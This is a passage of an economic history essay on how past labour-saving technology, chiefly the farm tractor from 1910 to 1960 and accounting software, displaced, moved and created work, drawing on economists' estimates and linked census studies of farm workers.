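# Job change and job loss after past automation: the tractor, and accounting after spreadsheets and ERP systems

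## How a labour-saving machine can remove work, move it or add to it

Labour-saving machinery is equipment or software that lets people produce the same output in fewer hours. People have argued for at least two centuries over what it does to employment. The Luddites smashed stocking frames in 1811, John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930, and American commissions later debated whether automation threatened full employment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) sketches this history. Two American cases that often come up are the tractor, which spread across farms from the 1910s, and the spreadsheet, which reached offices after 1979. A spreadsheet is a program that recalculates a table of figures whenever one of them changes.

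Those who cite these cases usually reason from precedent. Earlier machines took over work that people did; some jobs disappeared, others appeared, and employment as a whole held up; so the next machine will have the same result. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, counts ten chains of this kind from eight speakers, and sets against them the forecast that AI will break the pattern. The investor Marc Andreessen takes the stronger line that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Andreessen grants that the tractor eliminated many unskilled ploughing jobs, so the claim has to be about jobs in total. The economist Wassily Leontief drew the opposite lesson from the same machine in 1983. Leontief expected the role of people in production to shrink as the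 role of horses on the farm had shrunk, a comparison that Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*

Both sides can use the tractor because the word "jobs" may refer to any of five things:

- a task, meaning one piece of work within a job, such as ploughing a field or adding up a ledger column;
- a job, meaning the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do;
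- an occupation, meaning all the jobs of one kind, such as telephone operator;
- the incumbent workers, meaning the people already in the occupation when the machine arrives;
- total employment, meaning everyone at work in a town or a country.

In telephone switching, a machine took over the task and most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which held the monopoly on the US telephone network, replaced hand switching with mechanical switching city by city. Employment of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of the change, according to research that Autor and colleagues cite. Those figures alone don't show what happened to the operators or whether total employment in the city fell.

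*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports an estimate that each additional industrial robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but total local employment did not fall, because services expanded. More of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing than from immediate dismissals. Some of the people affected had therefore never held a manufacturing job, and a study that followed only existing workers would miss them. A study of total employment alone would miss both them and the workers who were dismissed.

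### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Much of the vocabulary for these changes comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, meaning machines and software. Suppose kneading takes four of every ten hours of work in a bakery, and the bakery buys a machine that kneads. It now needs four fewer hours of labour in every ten to make the same amount of bread. This fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over tasks that people did is called the displacement effect.

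Bread also becomes cheaper to make. If the price falls, customers buy more bread or spend what they save on something else. Both create work for people, including the shaping and selling that the machine does not do. Economists call this rise in demand for labour the productivity effect. The bakery may also start to offer new services, such as decorating cakes to order. When new tasks appear that people do better than machines, demand for labour rises. Economists call this the reinstatement effect.

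In this framework, the gains do not necessarily cancel the loss. Automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced, and it can lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. New tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. The outcome therefore depends on how much cheaper the machine makes the product and on whether new tasks arrive. If a machine costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces, it displaces just as many of them as a cheap one would but hardly lowers the product's price.

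Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to American industries and attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the movement of tasks from industry-level data rather than observing it directly, so the size of each effect depends on their model. Still, the finding suggests that a strong offset to displacement is not guaranteed, since the offset was strong in some decades and weak in others within the same economy.

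In 1891 the British economist David Schloss rejected as untenable the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, which he called the "theory of the Lump of Labour". Economists have since used his argument to answer the fear of machines. Autor and colleagues agree that the amount of work is not fixed, but they do not think this settles the matter. Demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant, and in the United States that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. People may want ever more goods and services while machines become the cheaper way to supply them.

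New jobs may appear at different firms from those that cut them. Between 1982 and 1998, when computers were spreading through American offices, new firms added an average of 2.78 million payroll jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million on net. These figures include every cause of job change, so Esposito and Zhang, who compiled them, also compared industries by their exposure to automation patents. By 1982 the more exposed industries had clearly lost more employment at existing firms. The estimate of later growth at new firms in those industries is too imprecise to rely on. The data are consistent with losses showing up in the statistics before gains, and a person who loses a job at an old firm will not necessarily get one that opens at a new firm years later.

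### The arithmetic of demand

Within a single industry, a labour-saving machine's effect on employment depends largely on how much more people buy when the price falls. Employment, measured in hours, equals output multiplied by hours per unit of output. If a machine halves the hours per unit, output has to double to keep employment the same. Price elasticity of demand, written *e* here, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

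The economist James Bessen worked out the simplest case. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, assumes that labour is the only cost, that the wage stays the same and that competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. Halving the hours then halves the price, and at a constant elasticity halving the price multiplies output by 2^*e*. Half the hours on each unit, times that many more units, gives:

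employment after ÷ employment before = ½ × 2^*e* = 2^(*e*−1)

Employment rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if it is below.

Labour is seldom the only cost. If wages make up half the price, and other costs such as materials and rent make up the rest, halving the hours per unit lowers the price by only 25 per cent. Output then grows by a factor of (4/3)^*e*, and employment becomes ½ × (4/3)^*e* of what it was. Employment rises only if *e* is greater than ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), which is about 2.4. The table gives the change in employment when hours per unit halve.

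| Price elasticity (*e*) | Labour is the whole cost | Labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −38% | −45% |
| 1 | no change | −33% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |
| 2.4 | +164% | about no change |
| 3 | +300% | +19% |

The right-hand column is more realistic for most industries, but it still leaves out the price of the machine, which would shrink the price cut further. Growth in an automating industry therefore requires either buyers who respond strongly to lower prices or a product whose cost is mostly labour.

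In the nineteenth century, American demand for cotton cloth grew faster than output per worker. Bessen reports that output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much labour. If falling prices alone had driven the increase in consumption, the price elasticity of demand would have been about 1.35, but incomes were rising too. Bessen's explanation, set out in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, is that the average adult owned one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century, so cheaper cloth met a large pent-up demand. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts sold little more. Employment in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade.

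Labour productivity in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the middle of the nineteenth century and the 1900s, not far behind the 3 per cent in cotton textiles. Yet agriculture's share of employment fell while employment in cotton mills soared. Richer households spend a smaller part of their budget on necessities such as food, so rising incomes create little extra demand to offset the labour saved. *AI and jobs* (2025) likewise argues that as households grow richer today, they may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care.

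The arithmetic applies to an industry, and an occupation within that industry can fare differently. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise the total amount used. The paradox carries over to an occupation only if demand for the occupation's work responds strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the worker. The telephone operators did not meet the second condition. If a call no longer needs any hand switching, growth in the number of calls cannot bring that work back.

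### Counting new work

The reinstatement effect is the hardest of the three to observe, because official statistics sort people into a few hundred broad occupations. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, used a more detailed source, the index of about 35,000 occupational titles that the US Census Bureau keeps to classify the job descriptions people write on their census forms. When census coders repeatedly find a description that fits none of the titles, managers review it and may add one. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 to identify new titles, using software and hand checks, and excluded rewordings of old ones. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

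The Bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so the researchers estimated it. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. By this estimate, roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

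A new job title does not always mean an added job. Restaurants employed people to look after the wine long before 2010, but the census classified them under a general heading for restaurant servers. Many new titles mark a specialism within old work, as when an electrician becomes a solar electrician. Even when the work is new, existing workers may do it. The Wright brothers each reported their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventor in 1910. The Census Bureau also does not systematically remove extinct titles from its index, so the index records new titles but cannot be used to measure how many have disappeared.

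The estimate also depends on the method. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues matched individual workers' own descriptions to job titles and found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method implies about one in three. The new count is probably too low, because the researchers required a closer match before they called a job new, but the gap is wide enough to make the 60 per cent figure look high. The new method cannot test that figure, because changes to the census codes prevent it from identifying titles introduced in 1970 or earlier.

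In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues used the text of patents to separate automation innovations, which resemble the tasks workers perform, from augmentation innovations, which resemble the goods and services an occupation produces. New job titles tended to appear in occupations more exposed to augmentation patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and employment fell in the occupations exposed to those patents.

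This pattern could arise without either kind of patent causing it, for instance if inventors turn to occupations that are already growing. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects who gets the technology and affects the outcome only through it. Their instrument was the set of breakthrough inventions made two decades earlier, which steered later patenting towards some occupations and away from others. The results held, but they rely on the assumption that those older breakthroughs affected employment only through the later patents, which no test can fully confirm.

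Few of these estimates show whether displaced workers take up the new work, and the limited evidence suggests that they don't. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new job titles and workers aged 55 to 64 the least likely. In 1950 more than four in ten workers with new titles were in production or clerical occupations, whereas in 2011–2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers.

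To follow individuals, researchers use linked census data, which match records of the same person from one census to the next. Without these links, they cannot tell whether employers dismissed half the workers in an occupation or stopped recruiting and let the older ones retire. Autor and colleagues linked about 35 per cent of their workers between 1940 and 1950. Matching fails more often for people who changed their names, as most women then did on marriage, so the linked sample is not quite representative.

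### Clerks, accountants and auditors

The main special term in farm statistics is the man-hour, which is one hour of work by one person. In accounting, a company records each sale, purchase and payment in its accounts, which cover such things as cash, stock, wages and money that customers owe. The general ledger is the master record of all these accounts. At the end of a month, quarter or year, staff complete and check the books, a process known as the financial close. They compare the ledger's cash balance with the bank's figure and track down any difference. They also add costs that belong to the period but have not yet been billed, before producing the reports that managers and investors read.

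Three occupations share this work. A bookkeeping clerk records and checks transactions, usually without an accounting degree. An accountant prepares, analyses and explains financial records. An auditor is an accountant who checks financial statements and the records behind them, often for an outside firm.

When an electricity bill arrives in January for power used in December, the clerk enters it, the accountant makes sure the cost is counted in December, and the auditor may later pull the bill as part of a sample to check their work. A program that adds up columns without error removes far more of the clerk's work than of the accountant's, so the number of clerks can fall while the number of accountants grows.

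## How the tractor replaced horses and hours of farm work, 1910 to 1960

In 1910 about 12.1 million Americans, roughly a third of the workforce, worked on farms. Almost all the power they used came from animals or their own muscles. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) puts the number of petrol tractors in use that year at about 1,000. By 1960 there were more than 4.5 million, and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) calculates that tractors supplied 97 per cent of the pulling power on American farms.

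### From steam engine to general-purpose tractor

The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, were modelled on the wheeled steam engines that farmers had used for ploughing and threshing since the 1870s. These tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They could pull a plough over hard, dry ground or drive a stationary threshing machine by a belt, but they could do little else.

Smaller machines followed in the 1910s. Ford's Fordson, introduced in 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor and cost under $1,000. By the early 1920s it made up about three-quarters of American tractor sales. In January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395.

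The Fordson suited wheat much better than corn. Corn and cotton are row crops, so farmers must pass between the rows while the plants are growing to loosen the soil and kill weeds. The Fordson sat too low to do this without ruining the crop. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study by Gunlogson, who found that a tractor of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations in growing common grains but only 38 per cent in row crops. Gunlogson explained that this put corn farmers off because the remaining work still needed four to six horses, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. A corn farmer who bought a Fordson would still have had to feed almost as many horses as before.

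International Harvester, the largest of the established farm-equipment makers, began work on a tractor for row crops in 1919. Its executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only because the company's president had set aside money for it. The tractor, called the Farmall, appeared in 1924 and went into commercial production the next year. It stood high enough to clear growing plants, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that carries power from the engine to a towed implement. Competitors copied the design. General-purpose tractors of this kind made up 38 per cent of sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940.

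Two later improvements let tractors take over more of the work that horses still did. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tyres in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. The tyres made tractors suitable for hauling loads, which horses had done until then, and in some uses raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. In 1938 Ford adopted Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, which mounts the implement on the tractor so that the driver can raise and lower it hydraulically. With a horse-drawn plough, one or two workers had to lift the plough out of the soil at the end of each row, turn the team and set the plough down again. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

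### Why wheat farmers bought first

Gross tested whether the tractor's limits explain why some farmers bought one before others, using census records for 1,033 Midwestern counties. Soil and climate largely determine whether a county grows wheat or corn, so Gross could compare counties by the crops they grew in 1925 and treat the differences in crops as independent of the tractor. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat, while farmland in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up.

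The economic historian Sally Clarke argued in 1991 that Corn Belt farmers lacked credit in the 1920s, and that New Deal loans and price supports let them buy tractors in the 1930s. Gross doubts that credit was the main obstacle. By 1930, around 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25 per cent had a tractor, and farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors early despite widespread foreclosures. The pattern also held after Gross controlled for farm size, debt, New Deal spending and distance from dealers. A fixed difference between wheat country and corn country could explain why one led in adopting tractors, but not why the lead reversed once a tractor for corn existed.

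Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn counties as in wheat counties, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. That would have saved 111 million man-hours that year, or about 10 per cent of the region's hired farm labour. The delay was short, but corn farms kept using that labour for several years after wheat farms had mechanised.

Southern landlords had another reason to delay buying tractors. They still needed many workers to pick cotton by hand in the autumn and secured them with year-long tenancies, so a tractor that reduced spring work saved them little. Outside Texas and Oklahoma, few Southern farms had a tractor in 1940.

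### Why horses and tractors overlapped for so long

The table uses Olmstead and Rhode's figures to show three measures of the change. Their 1920 figure for farms with horses or mules is an extrapolation. The last column gives 1959 figures for farms and a 1960 figure for power.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 4% | 14% | 23% | 47% | 72% |
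| Farms with horses or mules | about 93% | 80% | 72% | 54% | 31% |
| Tractors' share of pulling power | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

In 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of farm power, yet fewer than 5 per cent of farms had a tractor and no draught animals. Farmers kept animals because early tractors could not do every task and because competition from the tractor made horses cheaper. The real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. Feed also became cheaper, partly because fewer animals were eating it. Studies from the period therefore found little difference in cost between farming with horses and farming with tractors, and later historians took this to mean that the tractor had only a small advantage.

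Olmstead and Rhode looked at whether it still paid to raise a new horse. They divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing a colt to the age of three, and found that both this ratio and the breeding rate fell sharply in the early 1920s. Breeders were cutting back while more than 20 million horses were still at work. The number of horses then fell slowly as the old ones died, much as an occupation can shrink when young people stop entering it.

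### Counting the hours

Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of the labour saved has two parts. The first comes from the US Department of Agriculture, which compared 1944 with 1917 to 1921. It estimated that tractors saved 940 million man-hours a year in field work and 760 million in feeding and caring for animals. The total, 1.7 billion, was about 8 per cent of the farm labour required in 1944.

No official estimate exists for the years after 1944, when new harvesting machines came into use alongside the tractor and it became hard to tell how much labor each machine had saved. Olmstead and Rhode calculated that, at the 1944 rate of hours per acre, the main field crops of 1959 would have needed 3.67 billion more man-hours than farmers spent on them, 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. To be cautious, they credited the tractor with three-quarters of the pre-harvest savings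 and none of the harvest savings. They then added the further fall in hours spent on animal care, from 792 million to 109 million, and subtracted about 100 million hours of extra work on tractor repairs.

| Source of the saving | Billion man-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, up to 1944 | 0.94 |
| Animal care, up to 1944 | 0.76 |
| Work before the harvest, 1944 to 1959 | 1.16 |
| Animal care less extra tractor repairs, 1944 to 1960 | 0.58 |
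| Total | 3.44 |

At 2,000 hours per worker a year, 3.44 billion man-hours is the work of 1.72 million people. That equals 24.3 per cent of farm employment in 1960 and 27.3 per cent of the decline of about 6.3 million in farm employment between 1910 and 1960.

Olmstead and Rhode chose assumptions that keep both percentages low. Their more generous version credits the tractor with all the hours saved before the harvest and a quarter of those saved during it, which would raise its share of the decline to about 35 per cent. The average farm work year was also usually shorter than 2,000 hours, at 1,640 to 1,790. At 1,700 hours, the same savings represent more workers, and the generous version reaches about 41 per cent. The tractor therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the lost farm employment.

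Other machines account for much of the rest of the decline. By 1944, cars and trucks were saving 1.5 billion man-hours a year in hauling and travel. Most of the 2.12 billion hours saved at harvest after 1944 came from combines, corn pickers, hay balers and cotton pickers. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, these two savings equal the work of about 1.8 million people. Adding the tractor's 1.72 million brings the total to roughly 3.5 million, a little over half the decline. Higher yields, larger and more specialised farms, and better-paid work elsewhere must account for the remainder.

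The estimate converts hours into "workers" by dividing them by a standard working year, so it does not show that 1.72 million people lost their jobs. Family members had spent much of the saved time on chores such as feeding the horses. Some farmers also kept farming but worked fewer hours on the farm. By 1954 almost half of American farm operators had paid work off the farm, and more than a million of them did it for over 200 days a year.

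### Horses, land and the number of farms

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained. Each adult farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding horses and mules on and off farms took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Work animals had also used 80 million acres of pasture, most of which farmers turned over to beef and dairy cattle.

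The tractor therefore increased the food supply in a way few labour-saving machines can. It cut the hours of work needed on each acre and also freed cropland equal to more than a quarter of the area American farmers harvested in 1910.

The tractor also reduced the number of farms. Farms had about two workers each throughout the period, and the ratio was 1.8 in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode divided 1.72 million workers by 1.8 and concluded that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, with an average size of 239 acres instead of 297. This method is crude and assumes that the ratio would have stayed the same without tractors, but surveys of individual farmers also suggest that tractors led to larger farms. Among Illinois farmers who said in 1916 that their tractors were profitable, about a third had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. A family with a tractor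 could work more land, and often bought or rented it from a neighbour.

### Why cheaper food did not bring more farm jobs

Farm employment would not have fallen if people had bought enough extra food to offset the labour saved. In 1910 American farming took 22.55 billion man-hours, or about 245 for each person in the country. In 1954 it took 11.96 billion, or about 72 per person. To keep the hours per person at their 1910 level, farmers in 1954 would have had to sell more than three times as much produce per person as they did.

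People buy only a little more food when its price falls or their incomes rise. Steckel and White use an income elasticity of demand for food of 0.2, which means that a 10 per cent rise in income raises food purchases by 2 per cent. Cheap cotton cloth had met a pent-up demand, but most Americans in 1920 already ate enough.

An individual farmer still had good reason to buy a tractor. One farm is too small to affect the price of wheat, so its owner could cut costs, plant more and earn more. When thousands of farmers did the same, output rose but buyers took only a little more, so the price fell. Farmers who had not mechanised then earned less for the same work. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra land and produce almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices between the wars and added to the pressure for government support. Low returns pushed labour and capital out of farming until output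 matched demand. Exports could have absorbed some of the surplus, but by 1954 they had slumped and unsold crops were piling up in storage.

### Work added elsewhere and the gain to the economy

Tractor manufacturing became a large industry. Six firms built tractors in 1905 and 186 did in 1921, though about two-thirds of the 186 had left the industry by 1924. In 1939 tractor factories employed more wage-earners than the rest of the farm-equipment industry combined.

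Making, fuelling and repairing tractors created much less work than tractors removed. In 1955 farmers spent $2.2 billion on tractors, of which $0.7 billion went on new machines, $1.1 billion on fuel and lubricants and $0.4 billion on repairs. If all of it had gone on wages at $1.65 an hour, the average in goods-producing industries in 1954, it would have paid for about 1.3 billion hours of work. That is less than two-fifths of the 3.44 billion hours that tractors saved by 1960. The true figure for the home market must be lower, because some of the money went on profits and interest, though tractors sold abroad would add some hours. Most of the people who left farming therefore had to find work unrelated to tractors.

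Steckel and White estimated the value of that shift by asking how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 without farm mechanisation. In their thought experiment, an outsider buys every tractor, combine and mechanical picker at its current value and takes away the knowledge of how to make them. Farmers spend the money on horses and mules but keep modern seeds and fertilisers. The money would be about enough, because the value of machines and work animals per acre, adjusted for inflation, was nearly the same in 1954 as in 1910.

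1. Every 100 acres of crops needs 6.82 work animals, the ratio in 1910. Those animals eat the produce of about 22 of the 100 acres.
2. Feeding them raises the cropland needed from 329 million acres to 429 million, more than the country had available. Steckel and White therefore drop most crop exports and the additions to stored surpluses, and allow for people eating slightly less because they are poorer. That brings the total down to about 382 million acres.
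3. At the number of workers per acre in each state in 1909, this land needs 14.4 million workers. The actual farm labour force in 1954 was equivalent to 5.98 million full-time workers.
4. The difference of 8.4 million workers, at 2,000 hours a year and $1.65 an hour, is worth $27.8 billion. Lost exports, stored crops and grazing land add $1.8 billion, and fuel that farmers no longer buy takes away $0.4 billion.

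The total is $29.2 billion, or 8.0 per cent of gross national product in 1954. A second version, using 1909 crops scaled up to the 1954 population, gives 8.6 per cent.

The 8.4 million workers here are nearly five times Olmstead and Rhode's 1.72 million. Steckel and White count combines and mechanical pickers as well as tractors, and they include the labour of growing feed. They also hold labour per acre at its 1909 level, which credits farm machinery with every other labour saving since then, including those from cars and trucks. A smaller problem is that they value each worker at 2,000 hours a year, though their 1910 figures imply about 1,860. Using 1,860 would reduce the gain to about 7 per cent. They also leave out the value of easier work and most of the effect of faster planting and harvesting on yields, which lowers their estimate.

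The result also assumes that everyone released from farming found a job at the average industrial wage. Steckel and White say the gain depends on such jobs being available. That assumption is reasonable for 1954 but much less safe for the Depression of the 1930s.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief (1983) warned in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that workers may share the fate of farm horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. By 1960 only about three million horses and mules were left.

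The earlier growth in horse numbers undermines the argument from precedent. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, reports that the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. In 1900, that record would have suggested that machines create work for horses, but this stopped being true after a machine arrived that, with three decades of improvement, could do nearly everything a horse did.

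Economists often reply that even a worker who is worse at everything keeps a comparative advantage in the task where they are least far behind. The essay tests this with an invented example. A tractor can plough 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and if it ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the owner is better off without the horse. Cheaper upkeep can only postpone this. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, similarly argues that wage cuts would not save jobs, just as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the horse's replacement but would not have prevented it. Tractors did replace horses, even though horses and hay both became much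 cheaper.

The main reply to Leontief is that people can move to other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, argue that people have an advantage over machines in new and more complex activities, and that horses never did. When railways replaced stagecoaches, the new industry needed engineers, repairers, conductors and managers, and people learned those jobs. A farm hand could likewise learn factory work, but a plough horse had no other work to do once trucks and tractors had taken over hauling and field work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people want some services from other people, and that people can own machines and vote, so they could share in the income from machines even if their labour lost its value.

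*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy that can settle into a balance between automation and new tasks, because automation makes labour cheaper and so weakens the incentive to automate further. If capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, however, machines end up doing every task in the model, and workers are replaced as horses were.

A more recent version of the reply, in the economics newsletter Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), is based on household spending. As goods became cheaper in the twentieth century, households spent more on health care, education and restaurants, which employ many people. Human work would disappear only if people could find nothing to buy with their savings that still required human labour. The newsletter also includes the best objection, from the economist Philip Trammell, that machines may keep producing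 new kinds of goods that draw spending away from human services.

The reply holds for the tractor, because producing food took a smaller share of American labour and other industries employed a larger one. But this is an argument about labour as a whole, and it would still be true if the people who left farming did not get the new jobs.

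## What happened to the people who worked the farms, 1910 to 1940

Three recent studies use linked census data to follow American farm workers through the decades when the tractor spread. Unlike farm employment totals, linked data can show whether a man who left a farm in the 1920s found a better job, a worse one or none. The studies use different methods and disagree on some points, but in all three the outcome depends heavily on the worker's age or on whether he owned land.

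### Midwestern men and boys

In *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, Eisner (2021) followed men and boys who lived in ten Midwestern states in 1910, when almost no farm had a tractor. She matched their 1910 census records to their 1930 records, and separately to their 1940 records, by name, birth year and birthplace.

Farmers chose whether to buy a tractor, and the most productive farms probably bought first and also hired more people. A simple comparison would therefore make the tractor look better for workers than it was. To address this, Eisner used the share of a county's farmland under hay, wheat and rye in 1910 as an instrumental variable to predict how many tractors the county would have. Early tractors suited these crops much better than they suited corn. A county with ten percentage points more of its farmland in these crops had about 0.026 more tractors per 100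 acres by 1930.

Wheat counties and corn counties may differ in other ways too, so Eisner's strictest test compares people who lived in the same county. In simplified form, it estimates:

outcome = *a* × (tractors × farm worker) + *b* × farm worker + county effect + personal characteristics

"Tractors" is the predicted number per 100 acres of farmland in the county. "Farm worker" is 1 for men who worked in farming in 1910 and 0 for men who did other work. The county effect accounts for anything that affected all residents alike, such as a new factory or a bank failure. The main estimate, *a*, measures how much the gap between farm workers and their neighbours changed as tractors became more common. Eisner then repeated the test for boys under 18, comparing those who lived on farms in 1910 with those who did not.

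The table gives *a* in percentage points for one additional tractor per 100 acres. Estimates in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Change in the chance of | Farm workers, by 1930 | Farm workers, by 1940 | Farm boys, by 1930 | Farm boys, by 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| having a job | −15.7 | −3.9 | (+8.0) | (−0.7) |
| being out of the labour force | +19.0 | +4.4 | (−2.5) | (+0.5) |
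| working in farming | (+1.0) | +6.3 | +38.3 | +33.1 |
| working in manufacturing | −2.3 | −5.5 | (+0.4) | −9.9 |
| living in a different county | (−1.0) | (+0.4) | (−7.7) | −7.7 |

Employment fell among existing farm workers, and nearly all of the drop was from men leaving the labour force, neither working nor looking for work. They did not move away in greater numbers or find factory work. The boys, by contrast, became much more likely to farm as adults.

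One extra tractor per 100 acres was a very large difference at the time. About a quarter of Midwestern farms had a tractor in 1930, or roughly 0.16 tractors per 100 acres for farms of 160 acres. At that density, the estimates imply that employment among the older farm workers fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to their neighbours, and the share of farm boys who went on to farm rose by about 6 points.

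By 1940 the employment loss had shrunk to a quarter of its earlier size. Eisner suggests that differences between counties may have evened out as tractors spread, and notes that the 1940 sample leaves out men who died in the 1930s. Age probably matters as well, because a man of 35 in 1910 was 65 by 1940, and many men that age had stopped working regardless of what their county grew.

The 1940 census was the first to ask about schooling and wages. For each additional tractor per 100 acres, farm boys were 14.6 percentage points less likely than other boys in the county to have had some high-school education, and as adults they earned $428 a year less in wages. They were also 16.1 points more likely to have more than $50 of income from other sources. The wage gap partly reflects that more of these boys became farmers, who may live by selling crops and earn no wages. Eisner concludes that the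 effect on their welfare is ambiguous.

### Reasons for caution

Eisner attributes the split between generations to the tractor changing the skills farming required, and to boys learning the new skills more easily than older men did. The evidence is indirect, because the census did not record whether anyone could drive or repair a tractor. Eisner also draws on interviews collected in Minnesota in the 1980s, in which one speaker thought a young farmer was no better at farming than his father but "a lot better at playing the game". The speaker was referring to cash-flow documents and marketing advisers, which came decades after the first tractors.

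The figures would also fit a more benign explanation. If a farm did well with a tractor, the father could afford to retire earlier and hand the farm to his son. That would raise the number of older men out of the labour force and the number of sons in farming without anyone being forced out of work.

Two of Eisner's own checks raise doubts about the size of the effects. The first compares estimates based on hay, wheat and rye, each of which separately predicts where tractors went. If each crop affected people only through tractors, the three estimates should be about the same, but in most cases they were not. Either tractors affected different groups differently or the crop mix is not a valid instrument.

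The second check applied the county comparison to men linked between 1900 and 1910, before tractors could have affected anyone, so a sound method should find no differences. But working men in the counties that would later buy tractors already differed in unemployment, labour-force participation and factory employment. For boys the differences were smaller and statistically insignificant. The check therefore casts less doubt on the finding that farm boys stayed in farming than on the finding that older workers lost employment. Some of that loss may reflect trends that began before the tractor.

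### Why county totals give a different picture

The 2021 study's linked records show farm workers becoming less likely than their neighbours to work in manufacturing. *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (Eisner, 2019), an earlier draft by the same economist, gave the impression of a large movement from farms to factories. It estimated that for each farm resident exposed to the tractor in 1910, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing employment grew by 0.2 jobs.

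Both results can be true, because a county total counts whoever lives there at each census. Suppose 1,000 people live on a county's farms in 1910. Without tractors, 700 of them die or leave over the next twenty years, and 700 others are born there or move in, so the total stays at 1,000. With tractors, the same 700 die or leave, but only 300 people replace them. The farm population falls to 600, a loss of 0.4 for each original resident. A study that followed the original residents would find no effect on them, because none of them did anything differently.

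In counties with more tractors, men who had worked outside farming in 1910 were more likely to be in manufacturing by 1940, so some of the new factory jobs may have gone to men who had never farmed. Others may have gone to women or to people who moved into the county after 1910, but the linked sample includes neither group.

It would therefore be a mistake to read the 0.2 jobs gained as farm workers who found factory work.

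### Farm owners and hired hands

Eisner's comparison puts people who ran farms and people who worked on them for wages in one group. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, separated them and found that mechanisation affected the two groups very differently.

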